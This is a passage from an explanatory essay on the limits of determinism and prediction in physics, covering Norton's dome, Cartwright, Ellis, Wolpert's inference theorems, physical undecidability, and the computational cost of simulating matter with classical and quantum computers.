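The trouble arises because the force grows so sharply near the top. On an ordinary rounded dome, the force near the top is proportional to *r*, and a ball that starts at rest there can only stay there. On Norton's dome, the force is proportional to √*r*, whose rate of change becomes infinite at *r* = 0, so the usual theorem guaranteeing a unique solution does not apply. If someone rolls a ball up Norton's dome at exactly the right speed, it reaches the top in a finite time and stops. A film of this played backwards shows the ball starting to move on its own. On a rounded dome, a ball rolled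 with just enough speed to reach the top keeps slowing down and never gets there.

Norton considers three objections to his dome example: that it leaves out part of Newtonian physics, that it is "unphysical", and that it uses illegitimate idealisations. He rejects all three. Abraham disagrees in *Norton's Dome*, arguing that such a dome is not a physically possible shape, and that Newton's laws can describe classical nature deterministically even if the equations allow several solutions for an unreal object.

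Abraham is right that the dome is no reason to expect real balls to start rolling spontaneously. Its surface has infinite curvature at the top, which nothing made of atoms can have, and quantum mechanics does not allow a ball to be exactly at rest in an exact position. But Norton's result still shows that Newton's laws are deterministic only with further restrictions on forces and shapes. Anyone who claims that a set of laws fixes what happens therefore also has to check that its equations give a single answer for states that actually occur.

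### Cartwright's patchwork of laws

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that the laws apply everywhere. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argues that a law of physics holds where conditions fit a scientist's model, often because somebody has shielded an experiment from disturbances. Other parts of the world may follow laws that belong to other sciences. She takes an example from Otto Neurath, a banknote blowing around a square in Vienna. Physicists have no model that gives its path, and Cartwright sees no good reason to assume that mechanics settles the path anyway.

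In a scathing review of the book, *Science: A "Dappled World" or a "Seamless Web"?* (2001), the physicist Philip W. Anderson objects that Cartwright treats quantum mechanics, electromagnetism and fluid dynamics as separate theories, when physicists have long known how they fit together. He also disputes her account of superconductivity, in which a cold metal carries current without resistance. He accepts that the theory published in 1957 may have been a model with a narrow range. But by 1965 physicists had developed it enough to deal with impure, messy metals, and had used its ideas to help explain puzzles about atomic nuclei.

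Anderson's stronger reply to the banknote is that Cartwright wrongly treats exact prediction as the main goal of science. A physicist who studies turbulent heat flow knows the fluid's equations very precisely, and knows from them that the details are unpredictable. So physicists would expect to be unable to predict the banknote's path even if the laws hold everywhere in the square.

The history of superconductivity shows that theories can apply beyond their original setting, but not that they apply in every setting. The argument from effective theories helps more here, because the Core Theory's accuracy depends on the particles' energy, not on how tidy the situation is. The air molecules hitting a banknote have energies of about 0.04 eV each, well within the range physicists have tested. Cartwright could answer that untidy arrangements of matter bring in new influences, but she would then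 face the demand Carroll makes of people who think brains are an exception.

### Ellis's game of chess

George Ellis, a mathematician who works on cosmology, accepts that physics underlies everything in a chess player's body, but argues in *Physics and the Real World* (2005) that it gives an incomplete account of what causes a move. An extraterrestrial who knew physics and watched a game would be puzzled that some pieces move only diagonally. In his account, they move this way because the players follow the rules of chess, so the rules affect how the electrons and protons in the players' hands move. Ellis calls this top-down causation. He adds that the rules are not brain states, since they can also exist in a book or a computer.

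The extraterrestrial is puzzled partly because it lacks data. The rules leave physical traces in the players' brains, which would be different if the players had learned different rules. An observer who knew the exact state of both brains and the surroundings, and could do the calculation, would find a high chance that a hand will slide a certain piece diagonally, without needing the concept of a bishop.

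Ellis has a better case about explanation. Philosophers use the example of a pigeon that pecks at any red tile and is shown a crimson one. The tile's redness explains the peck better than its exact shade does, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet tile. Likewise, the rule explains the diagonal move better than a full description of the player's neurons does, because many other brain states would have led to the same move.

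Ellis also argues that it is absurd to think particles in the early universe were positioned so precisely that the *Mona Lisa* was inevitable. Quantum randomness, which chaotic systems amplify, would have spoiled any such arrangement. If the randomness is real, this is a good argument against determinism, but not against the restated thesis, under which physics fixed only the painting's probability, which may have been tiny. Natural selection, which Ellis uses to explain how order built up, also works through physical organisms and their surroundings.

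He goes further and writes that top-down influences determine which of the physically possible outcomes occur. If they do this by changing the odds, the physiological evidence counts against the claim. Otherwise, an account of these influences is a second description of what the physics already covers.

*Emergence, Downwards Causation and the Completeness of Physics* argues that the standard wordings of the first premise do not exclude emergent causes acting downwards. For example, a brain state might produce a new mental property, which then affects the neurons. The brain state would still determine the chance of an arm movement, but calculating that chance from the Core Theory alone would give the wrong answer. Defenders of the closure argument therefore need the stronger premise that the chances are those given by the known physical laws.

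### Whether levels exist in the world or only in our models

Another objection is that theories for different scales do not join smoothly. When light passes through a glass of water, it can form a bright curve on the table. Ray optics, which treats light as travelling along lines, predicts infinite brightness at the edge of this curve, while wave optics predicts a finite peak with fine stripes beside it. As the wavelength gets shorter, the stripes become narrower and the peak brighter, but the wave pattern never settles into the ray pattern. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that physicists need ideas from both theories to understand what happens near the edge.

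Something similar happens between Einstein's physics and Newton's. In Newton's theory, everyone agrees on which distant events happen at the same time, but in Einstein's, observers moving relative to one another disagree. They would disagree however fast light travelled, unless its speed were infinite. Some critics conclude from such cases that physics is a patchwork, with separate kinds of things at each scale.

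These examples show that one theory can be hard to derive from another, but they do not show that the more basic theory leaves anything undecided. Wave optics gives the correct brightness at the edge, where ray optics fails. The difficulty arises when physicists try to recover the older theory from the newer one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, argues that people mistake features of their models for features of the world. "No one has ever caught physics simplifying its calculations", he writes in *Reductive Reference*. In *Reductionism* (2008), he recalls a former naval gunner who insisted that relativity gives the wrong answer for artillery shells because shells obey Newton's laws. Yudkowsky replied that relativity is always more accurate, although the calculation might take too long. For a shell travelling at 800 metres per second over 20 kilometres,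 the relativistic correction is roughly a ten-millionth of a metre. The gunner can ignore a correction that small, but it still applies to his shell.

Yudkowsky's main example is a Boeing 747. Engineers model its flight without representing quarks, because a quark-level model would be too large to store or run. He says that such a model, if anyone could run it, would predict the flight better than aerodynamics does. It would not represent the wings separately, but someone could work out where they were from the particles. He concludes that reality has only one level, and that the division into levels is a feature of our models.

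Commenters on the essay object that nobody can test the quark-level model. They are right, and the claim is inferred from smaller systems, as is Carroll's claim about brains. Another commenter asks whether a scientist's mind exists only in the scientist's mind. Yudkowsky's treatment of wings suggests that the arrangement of particles could determine what someone is thinking, just as it determines where a wing is.

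But he overstates his case when he puts levels entirely in the map. Engineers choose which variables to use, but whether those variables predict the flight depends on how air behaves. Air pressure and speed predict it because most differences between individual molecules average out. A level can therefore be a real pattern in the world without adding any force to those between particles.

### What "in principle" promises

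When people say that physics settles everything "in principle", they have in mind something like Laplace's intellect. If they are right, this intellect could give the correct odds for all movements of matter, including those of the hands that move chess pieces and sign cheques, without adding intentions or money as extra causes. The case for this is strong for ordinary matter but less direct for brains.

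If a collapse account is true, even this intellect could give only probabilities for what the silver atom will do. It also could not work out who is winning at chess from a list of particle positions alone. The physical state may settle whether a king is in checkmate, but the intellect would also need to know which arrangements count as checkmate.

The laws alone settle even less than the laws and the state together. Anderson notes that the quantum mechanics of chemical bonds does not imply the details of the genetic code, although nothing in molecular biology conflicts with quantum mechanics. When the consequences of a theory are too hard to work out, he says, physicists have to "cheat" by looking to nature for hints. Biologists learned the genetic code by experimenting on the contents of cells.

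## Proofs that a predictor inside the world cannot predict all of it

Laplace's intellect could predict the future of a deterministic world if it stayed outside that world and kept its conclusions to itself. People and computers are part of the world they predict, and their predictions can change it. Several proofs show that no predictor inside the world can answer every question about the future, even if it knows the laws perfectly.

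### A machine that does the opposite

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), the philosopher Jenann Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light, which she calls a counterpredictive device. When someone types in a prediction of which light will flash next, the box flashes the other one.

The box is compatible with determinism. It follows a fixed rule that a few lines of code can implement. If someone types "green", the laws and the state of the box ensure that it flashes red. An onlooker who sees the word can easily predict the flash, as long as nobody gives the box that second prediction.

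Let *f*(*p*) be what happens after someone announces the prediction *p*. The announcement is accurate only if *f*(*p*) = *p*. For the box, *f*(green) is red and *f*(red) is green, so no accurate announcement exists. Other systems have one. Suppose that when a newspaper forecasts a turnout of *p* per cent, the actual turnout is 40 + *p*/5 per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent will come true, even though it affects the result.

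Suppose a computer in a deterministic world knows the laws and the complete state of the world an hour ago, and has to type its prediction into the box. Anything it types will be wrong. This is puzzling because the laws and that state imply which light will flash, so the computer should be able to deduce it. A faster computer would also fail, because the box responds only after it receives the prediction.

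Ismael concludes that no part of the world could have this knowledge. In Newton's physics, a list of past events implies what happens next only when combined with the premise that nothing else exists, because an unlisted object could arrive and interfere. An observer inside the world can keep adding to the list but can never learn that it is complete. In relativity, influences come from too far away for anyone here to know about them before they arrive, like the starlight that caught Mary's eye.

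This cannot be the whole explanation, because distant stars hardly matter to a box in a quiet room. Ismael also points out that the prediction is one of the causes of the flash. The computer has to work out what it will type before it can work out what the box will do, and each conclusion it reaches is a reason to type something else.

She notes that forecasters can ignore such effects when they predict tides in New Zealand, but not when they predict elections or share prices, because voters and investors act on forecasts. The effect can also help the predictor. If a computer has to predict the next word on its own screen, whatever word it displays is correct. Ismael thinks decisions are similar. Deciding to go for a walk makes the prediction "I will go for a walk" likely to come true.

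### Wolpert's inference devices

The computer scientist David Wolpert found a limit that applies even if nobody reveals the prediction. His *Physical limits of inference* (2007) gives a single definition that covers devices for predicting, observing and remembering. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) presents it more simply.

Let *U* be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws allow, each covering all of space and time. In a history *u*, the device has a setup *X*(*u*), which includes the question it faces, and gives an answer *Y*(*u*), which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device is the pair of functions (*X*, *Y*). Both depend on the history because the device is part of the universe.

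Let Γ(*u*) be any quantity, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy at noon. The device *infers* Γ if, for each possible value γ, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" In every history with that setup, *Y*(*u*) must be 1 if Γ(*u*) = γ, and −1 otherwise.

The proof that every device fails somewhere takes three steps:

1. Let the quantity be the device's own answer, so that Γ = *Y*.
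2. To infer it, the device needs a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer no?"
3. In every history with that setup, *Y*(*u*) would have to be 1 exactly when *Y*(*u*) is −1, which is impossible.

Wolpert turns this into a question about the state of the universe. Suppose *V*′ is the set of states that the universe could be in at noon, under deterministic laws, if the device is answering yes at 11 a.m. We then ask the device, "Will the universe be outside *V*′ at noon?" If it answers yes, the universe will be inside *V*′, so the answer is wrong. If it answers no, and different states never merge into one, the universe will be outside *V*′, so the answer is wrong again.

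Extra time doesn't help the device, and neither does storing the correct answer in its memory beforehand. Building a second device for the questions the first gets wrong doesn't help either, because the two devices, together with whatever chooses between them, count as one larger device, and the theorem applies to it too.

Wolpert's proof assumes very little and does not depend on chaos, quantum theory or a limit on the speed of signals. It would hold in a finite, deterministic universe, and for a machine that could solve problems no ordinary computer can.

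Wolpert proves that no two devices can infer each other if they are *distinguishable*, meaning that every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other. He illustrates this with a grid in which each square is a possible history and contains a purple arrow and a yellow arrow, each pointing up or down. The purple device's setup is the row and its answer is the purple arrow. The yellow device's setup is the column and its answer is the yellow arrow.

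To infer the yellow device's answer, the purple device needs one row in which the two arrows agree in every square and another in which they disagree in every square. To infer the purple device's answer, the yellow device needs one column of each kind. But the row where the arrows always agree crosses the column where they always disagree, and the arrows in that shared square cannot both agree and disagree.

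A device *strongly* infers another if it can force the other into any setup and then correctly answer questions about the result, much as one computer can run another's programs. No two devices can do this to each other. If they could, device A could choose a setup that made its answer match B's, and B could choose a setup that forced A into that same setup but made B's answer the opposite of A's, which is a contradiction. So a universe can contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others. Wolpert jokingly calls his results a "monotheism theorem", although they do not imply that such a device exists. A physical device of this kind would need infinitely many setups and could keep its status only for a moment, because its later self would count as another device.

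The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* that such a limit "always seemed pretty obvious" to him, and he doubts that Laplace would have disagreed. He has a point, since Laplace never placed his intellect inside the universe. Wolpert's contribution is to show how few assumptions the limit needs.

The theorems are about guaranteed correctness, and some weaken greatly if a device may sometimes be wrong. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than guessing. Two distinguishable devices can infer each other with accuracies arbitrarily close to 1 if the setup combinations that cause a clash are rare. If each device has two equally likely setups, independent of the other's, the product of their accuracies cannot exceed one quarter. Both can then reach one half,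 which means being right three times in four.

### Why a part cannot record the whole

A simpler argument concerns storage. If a world consists of ten switches, each on or off, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. If three of those switches serve as a computer's memory, the memory has only eight states. Each must stand for 128 states of the world on average, so the memory cannot record exactly which state the world is in.

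Five switches could serve as a memory of the positions of five others, but a complete record of the world would have to include the memory too. If the memory has *m* states and the rest of the world has *r*, the whole world has *m* × *r* states, which is more than the memory can distinguish unless the rest can never change. *Facing Complexity* (2011) treats this as a paradox, much like the regress of records that Laplace's intellect would face inside the universe.

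This counting argument fails for an infinite memory. An infinite part can have as many states as the whole, just as there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. But *Epistemic horizons from deterministic laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2025) cites a result by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein that limits how much information a bounded system can hold. If he is right, no agent of limited size has an infinite memory.

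A short description could capture the world if the world were regular enough. If the other seven switches always moved together, they would have only two states between them, and one memory switch could record which. Physical laws compress information in this way. Newton's law of gravitation replaces tables of planetary motion with one formula, but an astronomer using it must still supply the planets' positions and velocities at some moment.

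Most states cannot be compressed much. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than ten digits shorter. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits. The same counting applies to the molecules in a pan of water, so nearly all the arrangements that fit a given temperature have no short description that identifies them uniquely.

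The world's actual state might be one of the rare exceptions. *Strong Determinism* discusses laws that would fix the entire history of the universe without any information about its state at a particular time. Such laws would compress everything but might still be little help to someone inside the universe. In a many-worlds universe, for example, a short law could fix all the branches, but a person would need a lot of data to specify which one they were in.

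Even an agent with plenty of memory may be unable to learn the state of another object. Fankhauser and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for an invented deterministic world, in which a system has *n* positions and *n* momenta (momentum is mass times velocity). Agents in this world are made of the same material as everything else and can directly read only their own positions. Such an agent can learn at most *n* independent quantities about another system, so it can find out a particle's position or its momentum, but not both. This resembles the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, although that world's laws are essentially classical. The result shows that agents inside a deterministic world can be unable to learn part of its state, but it doesn't show that this is true of our world.

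### Undecidable questions about physical systems

A *Turing machine* is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no such machine can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that used the checker to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite, like Ismael's box. Mathematicians call a problem *undecidable* if no single procedure answers every case correctly.

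Some questions about a physical system that can imitate any Turing machine are undecidable. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* describes an early example, a kind of pinball machine with a single ball that Cristopher Moore designed on paper in 1990. The endless digits of the ball's starting position represent the symbols on the Turing machine's tape. Curved bumpers shift these digits left or right, much as multiplying by ten does in Bricmont's example, and the ball leaves the box if the calculation stops. No procedure can therefore decide, for every arrangement of bumpers and every starting position, whether the ball will get out. Unlike in ordinary chaos, prediction can fail even when the starting position is known exactly.

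Other designs for billiard-like computers, some older than Moore's, relied on many balls, moving walls or a third dimension. Miranda and Ramos (2025) proved in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* that one ball on a flat table with fixed walls is enough. Small slanted walls send the ball left if the symbol it represents is 0 and right if it is 1. If the calculation stops, the ball hits a wall squarely and retraces its path; otherwise its path never repeats. So no procedure can decide, for every starting point, whether the ball's path repeats.

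Nobody could build this table. To read the symbol ten places along the tape, it needs about a million walls for each of the two symbols, and each wall must be 3⁻³² times as wide as the strip where the ball starts. If that strip is a metre wide, each wall is narrower than the radius of a proton, and the walls for more distant symbols are narrower still.

Physicists often ask whether a material is gapped or gapless. The *spectral gap* is the energy needed to lift a material out of its lowest-energy state. A material is gapped if this energy stays above some fixed amount however large the material is, and gapless if arbitrarily small amounts of energy are enough. In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it for every possible material, even from a complete description of how the material's particles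 interact.

The proof uses an imaginary flat material whose lowest-energy state combines all the steps of a computation. If the computation stops after *T* steps, the energy changes by only about 1/*T*². To make the effect large enough, the particles are arranged so that many copies of the computation run side by side. The proof then links the total energy to the gap, so that the material is gapped if the computation stops and gapless if it runs forever.

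Physicists and mathematicians have extended these results. According to Quanta Magazine, Cubitt, Pérez-García and others proved in 2020 that the spectral gap is undecidable even for a chain of particles. Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto showed in 2021 that it can be undecidable whether energy spreads evenly through a material. In the same year, Eva Miranda and others designed a flow of an idealised fluid in which no procedure can decide whether a floating object will ever reach a certain region. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025) shows undecidable behaviour in steady flows that obey the standard equations for fluids with internal friction.

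The undecidable behavior of the chain of particles is very fragile. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, explain that markers divide the chain into segments, each running its own copy of the computation. A marker adds half a unit of energy, and a segment lowers the energy by slightly more than half a unit. The proof depends on this difference, which for a segment of length *w* is at most 1/2^(2^*w*). At a length of ten, that is less than 10⁻³⁰⁸.

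Any fixed increase in the energy of each marker, however small, outweighs the surplus for all segments beyond a certain length. Longer computations then have no effect on the gap, so a computer can settle the question by checking chains up to that length. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia leave open whether the flat material is equally fragile, but they think no comparably simple change would disrupt it.

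Real materials are also finite. In principle, someone could list every configuration of a finite object and work out what happens to each, so undecidability needs something infinite, such as an endless tape or unlimited precision. Wolpert told Quanta Magazine that the results are profound but "ultimately have no implications for humans". Moore replied that scientists rely on infinite models, and climate scientists do treat the ocean as a continuous fluid. But they ask what it will do over a set period and to a limited precision, while the undecidable questions concern exact starting points and unlimited time.

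Undecidability also does not stop the ball from moving from one wall to the next. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) argues that undecidable statements about physics limit what people can know but not what the universe can do, unless some physical process can solve problems that no Turing machine can. Nobody has found such a process. One version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, described in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025), holds that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system. This is compatible with the undecidability results, because a computer can follow the ball for a thousand bounces and still be unable to determine whether it will ever leave.

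### Predictions that the proofs allow

Undecidability rules out a method that works for every case, but many individual cases are easy. A program that only prints one number obviously stops, and physicists can calculate the spectral gaps of many particular materials. Wolpert says his limits are often irrelevant because people usually want answers to particular questions. He proves that for any one quantity there is a possible device that infers it, so his theorem puts no single quantity out of reach of every device. This is only limited reassurance, because his definition of inference also counts answers that are right by accident.

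These proofs hardly limit a cook who predicts when a pan of water will boil. The water does not respond to the prediction, the cook needs only a few measurements, and an answer accurate to within a minute is good enough.

The proofs do not rule out predicting other people either, though that is harder. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson points out that arguments from self-reference do not show that one agent, Alice, cannot predict another, Bob. If Alice keeps her prediction from Bob, he cannot defy it. She also needs only slightly more computing power than he has. For example, a single program can simulate, in about *n*^2.0001 steps, any program that takes *n*² steps on an input of length *n*. Whether Alice could predict Bob from his particles then depends on how much data she could collect and how many steps the calculation would take.

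## What it would cost to compute with fundamental physics

Predicting a person, or even a litre of water, from individual particles would take an enormous amount of data. A litre of water contains about 3.3 × 10²⁵ molecules. Even if we treat each molecule as a point, with three numbers for its position and three for its velocity, describing them all takes 2 × 10²⁶ numbers. At the usual eight bytes per number, that is about 1.6 × 10²⁷ bytes. Storing this at one bit per atom would take all the atoms in nearly 130 litres of water.

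All of that is required before anyone has measured or calculated anything. Programs that simulate liquids typically advance the molecules by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per step. A one-kilowatt burner takes more than five minutes to boil the litre, so the simulation would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ steps. At a hundred operations per molecule per step, that comes to about 10⁴⁵ operations. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated, deliberately on the high side, that all the computers built up to about 2001 had performed 2 × 10³¹ operations.

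These requirements grow only in proportion to the amount of water, so two litres need twice the memory of one. They grow far faster in quantum mechanics, which governs how atoms bond.

### The equation for everyday matter

The physicists Robert Laughlin and David Pines (2000), in *The Theory of Everything*, write down the equation that describes air, water, rocks and people:

*i*ħ ∂Ψ/∂*t* = *H*Ψ

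Here Ψ is the quantum state and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. *H* adds up five kinds of energy: the motion of the electrons, the motion of the nuclei, the attraction between electrons and nuclei, the repulsion between electrons, and the repulsion between nuclei. The only inputs are Planck's constant and the masses and charges of the particles. The equation leaves out gravity and nuclear reactions, so it covers less than the Core Theory. Physicists have solved it accurately for single atoms and small molecules, and the answers agree with experiment in fine detail.

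The difficulty is the size of Ψ, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the particles. If describing one particle takes *N* numbers, describing *k* particles takes *N*ᵏ. On a coarse grid with ten points along each side of a box, *N* is 1,000. Two particles then take a million numbers, and the ten electrons in a single water molecule take 10³⁰. Many of these numbers are redundant because electrons are interchangeable, but the total still grows far too quickly.

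The growth is also exponential for the simplest particles. An electron's spin has two basic states, up and down, so 300 spins have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Describing a general quantum state of these spins takes one number for each combination. Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the observable universe could store about 10⁹⁰ bits.

Three hundred coins have just as many combinations, but a forecaster can simulate tossing them all a few thousand times and count the results. This works because probabilities are never negative. The numbers in a quantum state can be negative or complex, so large contributions can cancel, and a random sample may miss the small remainder that matters. Physicists call this the sign problem.

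Laughlin and Pines conclude that nobody can solve the equation accurately for more than about ten particles. They write that "No computer existing, or that will ever exist, can break this barrier". They accept that approximate calculations have explained the sizes of atoms and the strengths of chemical bonds. But they call these methods "art keyed to experiment", and say the methods are least reliable where experiments are scarce. Their examples of failure include high-temperature superconductors, which physicists discovered by luck.

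### Behaviour that does not depend on the details

Laughlin and Pines also argue that much of matter's behaviour depends little on its microscopic make-up. In a crystal that does not conduct electricity, the lowest-energy disturbances are sound waves, whatever atoms the crystal contains, so measuring the sound reveals little about the atoms. Laughlin and Pines call such stable states of matter *protectorates*, because a general principle protects their behaviour from the details. Superconductors and magnets are other examples.

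Some of these effects are exact. Simple electrical measurements on a superconducting ring give a particular combination of Planck's constant, the speed of light and the electron's charge to high accuracy, even though the ring contains a vast number of particles. Laughlin and Pines argue that an approximate calculation cannot predict an exact result, and that the effect therefore cannot be deduced from the equation.

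This goes too far, because physicists can sometimes derive an exact result from a symmetry of an equation without solving it. Laughlin and Pines explain sound in crystals this way. The equation treats all places alike, but the atoms of a crystal settle at particular places, and sound follows from that difference. Physicists usually cannot derive which orderly state a new material will settle into, and Laughlin and Pines say they need experiments to find out. Once they know the state, they can describe the material with a handful of measured quantities instead of the position of every atom.

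### Approximate methods and the ten-particle barrier

Exact calculations have advanced only slightly past ten particles. *Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction at Quadrillion-Determinant Scale* (2025) reports the largest so far, for one magnesium atom, which has twelve electrons. The calculation tracked more than 10¹⁵ ways of arranging the electrons in a limited set of places, and took just under 8.6 hours on 1,500 computing nodes. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to put twelve electrons into a hundred places, and adding a thirteenth electron would multiply that number by nearly seven.

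Approximate methods can handle much larger systems when the state has a structure they can exploit, most importantly limited *entanglement*. Two parts of a system are entangled when describing each part separately does not fully describe the whole. For a row of 60 sites, each with four possible states, a full list of combinations has 4⁶⁰ entries, or about 10³⁶. If the left and right sides of the row are only weakly entangled, a physicist can replace the list with a chain of much smaller tables, one for each site, linked to its neighbours. This is a *matrix product state*, the simplest kind of *tensor network*. With links of size 4,096, the chain holds about four billion numbers, which fit in the memory of one large computer.

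Chemists have used such methods on the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms in the enzyme that lets some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. A standard simplified model has 113 electrons in 152 places, which allows more than 10³⁶ arrangements, and researchers had often suggested that only a quantum computer could solve it. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) gives the model's lowest energy with an estimated uncertainty of about one kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard of accuracy in chemistry. The calculation combined matrix product states with a method that corrects a simple arrangement by moving a few electrons at a time.

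Laughlin and Pines were therefore right about exact solutions, but too pessimistic about accurate ones. The FeMo-cofactor result is still extrapolated from a series of approximations, with no guarantee that the error is as small as it seems. *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* (2025) points out that realistic models of the cluster include more electrons and the effects of its surroundings.

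Matrix product states work less well for predicting how a system changes over time. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) explains that entanglement usually grows rapidly as the system evolves. The links between the tables then have to grow, often exponentially with time.

### What quantum computers can simulate

A quantum computer avoids the long list by storing the state in another quantum system. Its basic units, called *qubits*, have two basic states each, so 300 qubits can represent 300 spins. Lloyd notes that such a machine can simulate any quantum system in which each part interacts with only a few others at a time. The machine needs about as many parts as the system has, and the number of operations is proportional to the time simulated.

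A common method splits *H* into simpler pieces, such as *A* and *B*, that the machine can apply separately. In units where ħ is 1, the evolution over a time *t* is approximately

e^(−*iHt*) ≈ (e^(−*iAt*/*n*) e^(−*iBt*/*n*))ⁿ

The machine applies *A* for a short time, then *B*, and repeats the pair *n* times. Doubling *n* roughly halves the error.

The claim that no computer will ever break the barrier is therefore wrong in principle for this kind of problem. But nobody can read out the whole final state. Each run ends with a measurement that gives one string of ups and downs, so estimating an average takes thousands of runs. Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* that the work of preparing the starting state or extracting the answer can cancel the gain.

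Some questions about matter are probably hard even for quantum computers. Around 1999, Alexei Kitaev proved that finding the lowest energy of an arbitrary collection of interacting qubits is at least as hard as any problem whose answer a quantum computer can check efficiently. Most researchers doubt that a quantum computer can solve all such problems quickly. Physical systems may not reach their lowest energy either. When molten glass cools, its atoms get stuck in a disordered arrangement, although a crystal would have less energy. A quantum computer could efficiently simulate the cooling, and the simulated atoms would get stuck in the same way.

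Hard cases may be rare among the molecules chemists care about. Kammerlander and colleagues list finding lowest energies as one of the problems for which researchers have promising quantum methods but still need to identify families of cases that ordinary computers can't solve.

### The contest between quantum and classical machines in 2025 and 2026

*Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models* (May 2026) describes an experiment by the company Q-CTRL on an IBM quantum processor. The Fermi–Hubbard model is a simplified picture of a solid in which electrons hop between neighbouring sites and the energy changes when two share a site. The team simulated a row of 60 sites with 120 qubits and estimated 7,260 quantities, such as how often a given site is occupied. The processor took 166 seconds. A classical simulation using a matrix product state took more than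 160 hours and became unreliable towards the end. On that basis, the team initially claimed a 3,000-fold speed-up, but later revised it to about 500-fold.

In June, *Pushing the Classical Frontier of 1D Fermi-Hubbard Quench Dynamics* (2026) reported a classical calculation that cut the advantage to 36-fold. The calculation used graphics processors and the model's symmetries, and took about 100 minutes. In August, Ouyang, Chi and Chan (2026) removed the remaining advantage. They calculated in *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation …'* that a classical simulation would need at most 120 graphics processors to produce all 7,260 quantities in less than 166 seconds, for about $30 of rented computing time.

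Earlier classical calculations followed the whole row forwards in time, so they had to represent the growing entanglement between its two sides. Ouyang and colleagues instead worked along the row, taking the entire history of one site at a time. This allowed much smaller links between neighbouring histories, and a size of 32 was enough to match the experiment's accuracy. The quantum processor's answers had been accurate, but the first classical benchmark did not exploit the problem's structure.

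Other claims have not been refuted. IBM (2026) announced in July that it and the company Qedma had simulated systems of up to 74 qubits for which several leading classical methods gave inconsistent answers. Some of those methods must have failed, but a better one could still succeed. The inconsistency also makes the quantum result hard to check. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* describes one way to check a result, used in a different experiment with 70 error-checked qubits. Researchers start with a circuit that an ordinary computer can simulate, then add operations that make it hard to simulate while keeping the same error checks. They use those checks to calculate a minimum accuracy for the hard circuit.

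Two-dimensional grids are harder for tensor networks than rows, because the boundary between two halves of a grid gets longer as the grid grows and can carry more entanglement. The company Phasecraft simulated such a grid in *Programmable digital quantum simulation of 2D Fermi-Hubbard dynamics using 72 superconducting qubits* (2025). Xu, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *QSim-Arena*, still describe when quantum computers gain a practical advantage as a central debate. They note that better classical methods have also narrowed claims based on 127 and as many as 567 qubits. Estimates for future quantum machines also change quickly. In October 2026, AI agents applying published techniques cut the projected running times for four small test problems by factors of 21 to 185 within a week.

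All these systems are tiny compared with a pan of water. The entropy of a litre of water at room temperature is about 4 × 10²⁶ bits. To hold that much, a quantum computer with one qubit per atom would need as many atoms as about four litres of water contain. Someone would also have to put the qubits into the water's actual state, which no measurement can fully reveal.

### Lloyd's limit on computing in the universe

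Lloyd also calculated how much computing the whole universe could have done since the Big Bang. He used a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin that limits how fast any system can change. A system with average energy *E* above its minimum can perform at most 2*E*/πħ elementary operations per second.

The region from which light has had time to reach us has a volume of roughly (*ct*)³, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the age of the universe. If matter has an average density ρ, its energy in that region is about ρ*c*² × (*ct*)³. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by *t* gives the total:

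operations ≈ ρ*c*⁵*t*⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰

The calculation ignores factors such as 2π and uses a density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10¹⁰ years. Lloyd's figure of 10⁹⁰ bits comes from the largest entropy the same matter could have. Including gravity might raise it to 10¹²⁰ bits, but he treats that number as provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity.

No computer made from the universe's matter could have performed more than 10¹²⁰ operations so far. Lloyd says a quantum computer would need at least that many operations to simulate the universe's history directly. A machine containing a millionth of the universe's energy would therefore need at least a million times the age of the universe to run the simulation. Vastola concludes that a Laplacean intellect inside the universe could not compute the distant past or future.

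The limit is much less restrictive for small systems. If all the energy in a kilogram of matter were available for computing, the same theorem would allow about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The 10⁴⁵ operations needed for the water's point-like molecules are far beyond any existing computer, but the laws of physics do not rule them out.

### Wolfram's computational irreducibility

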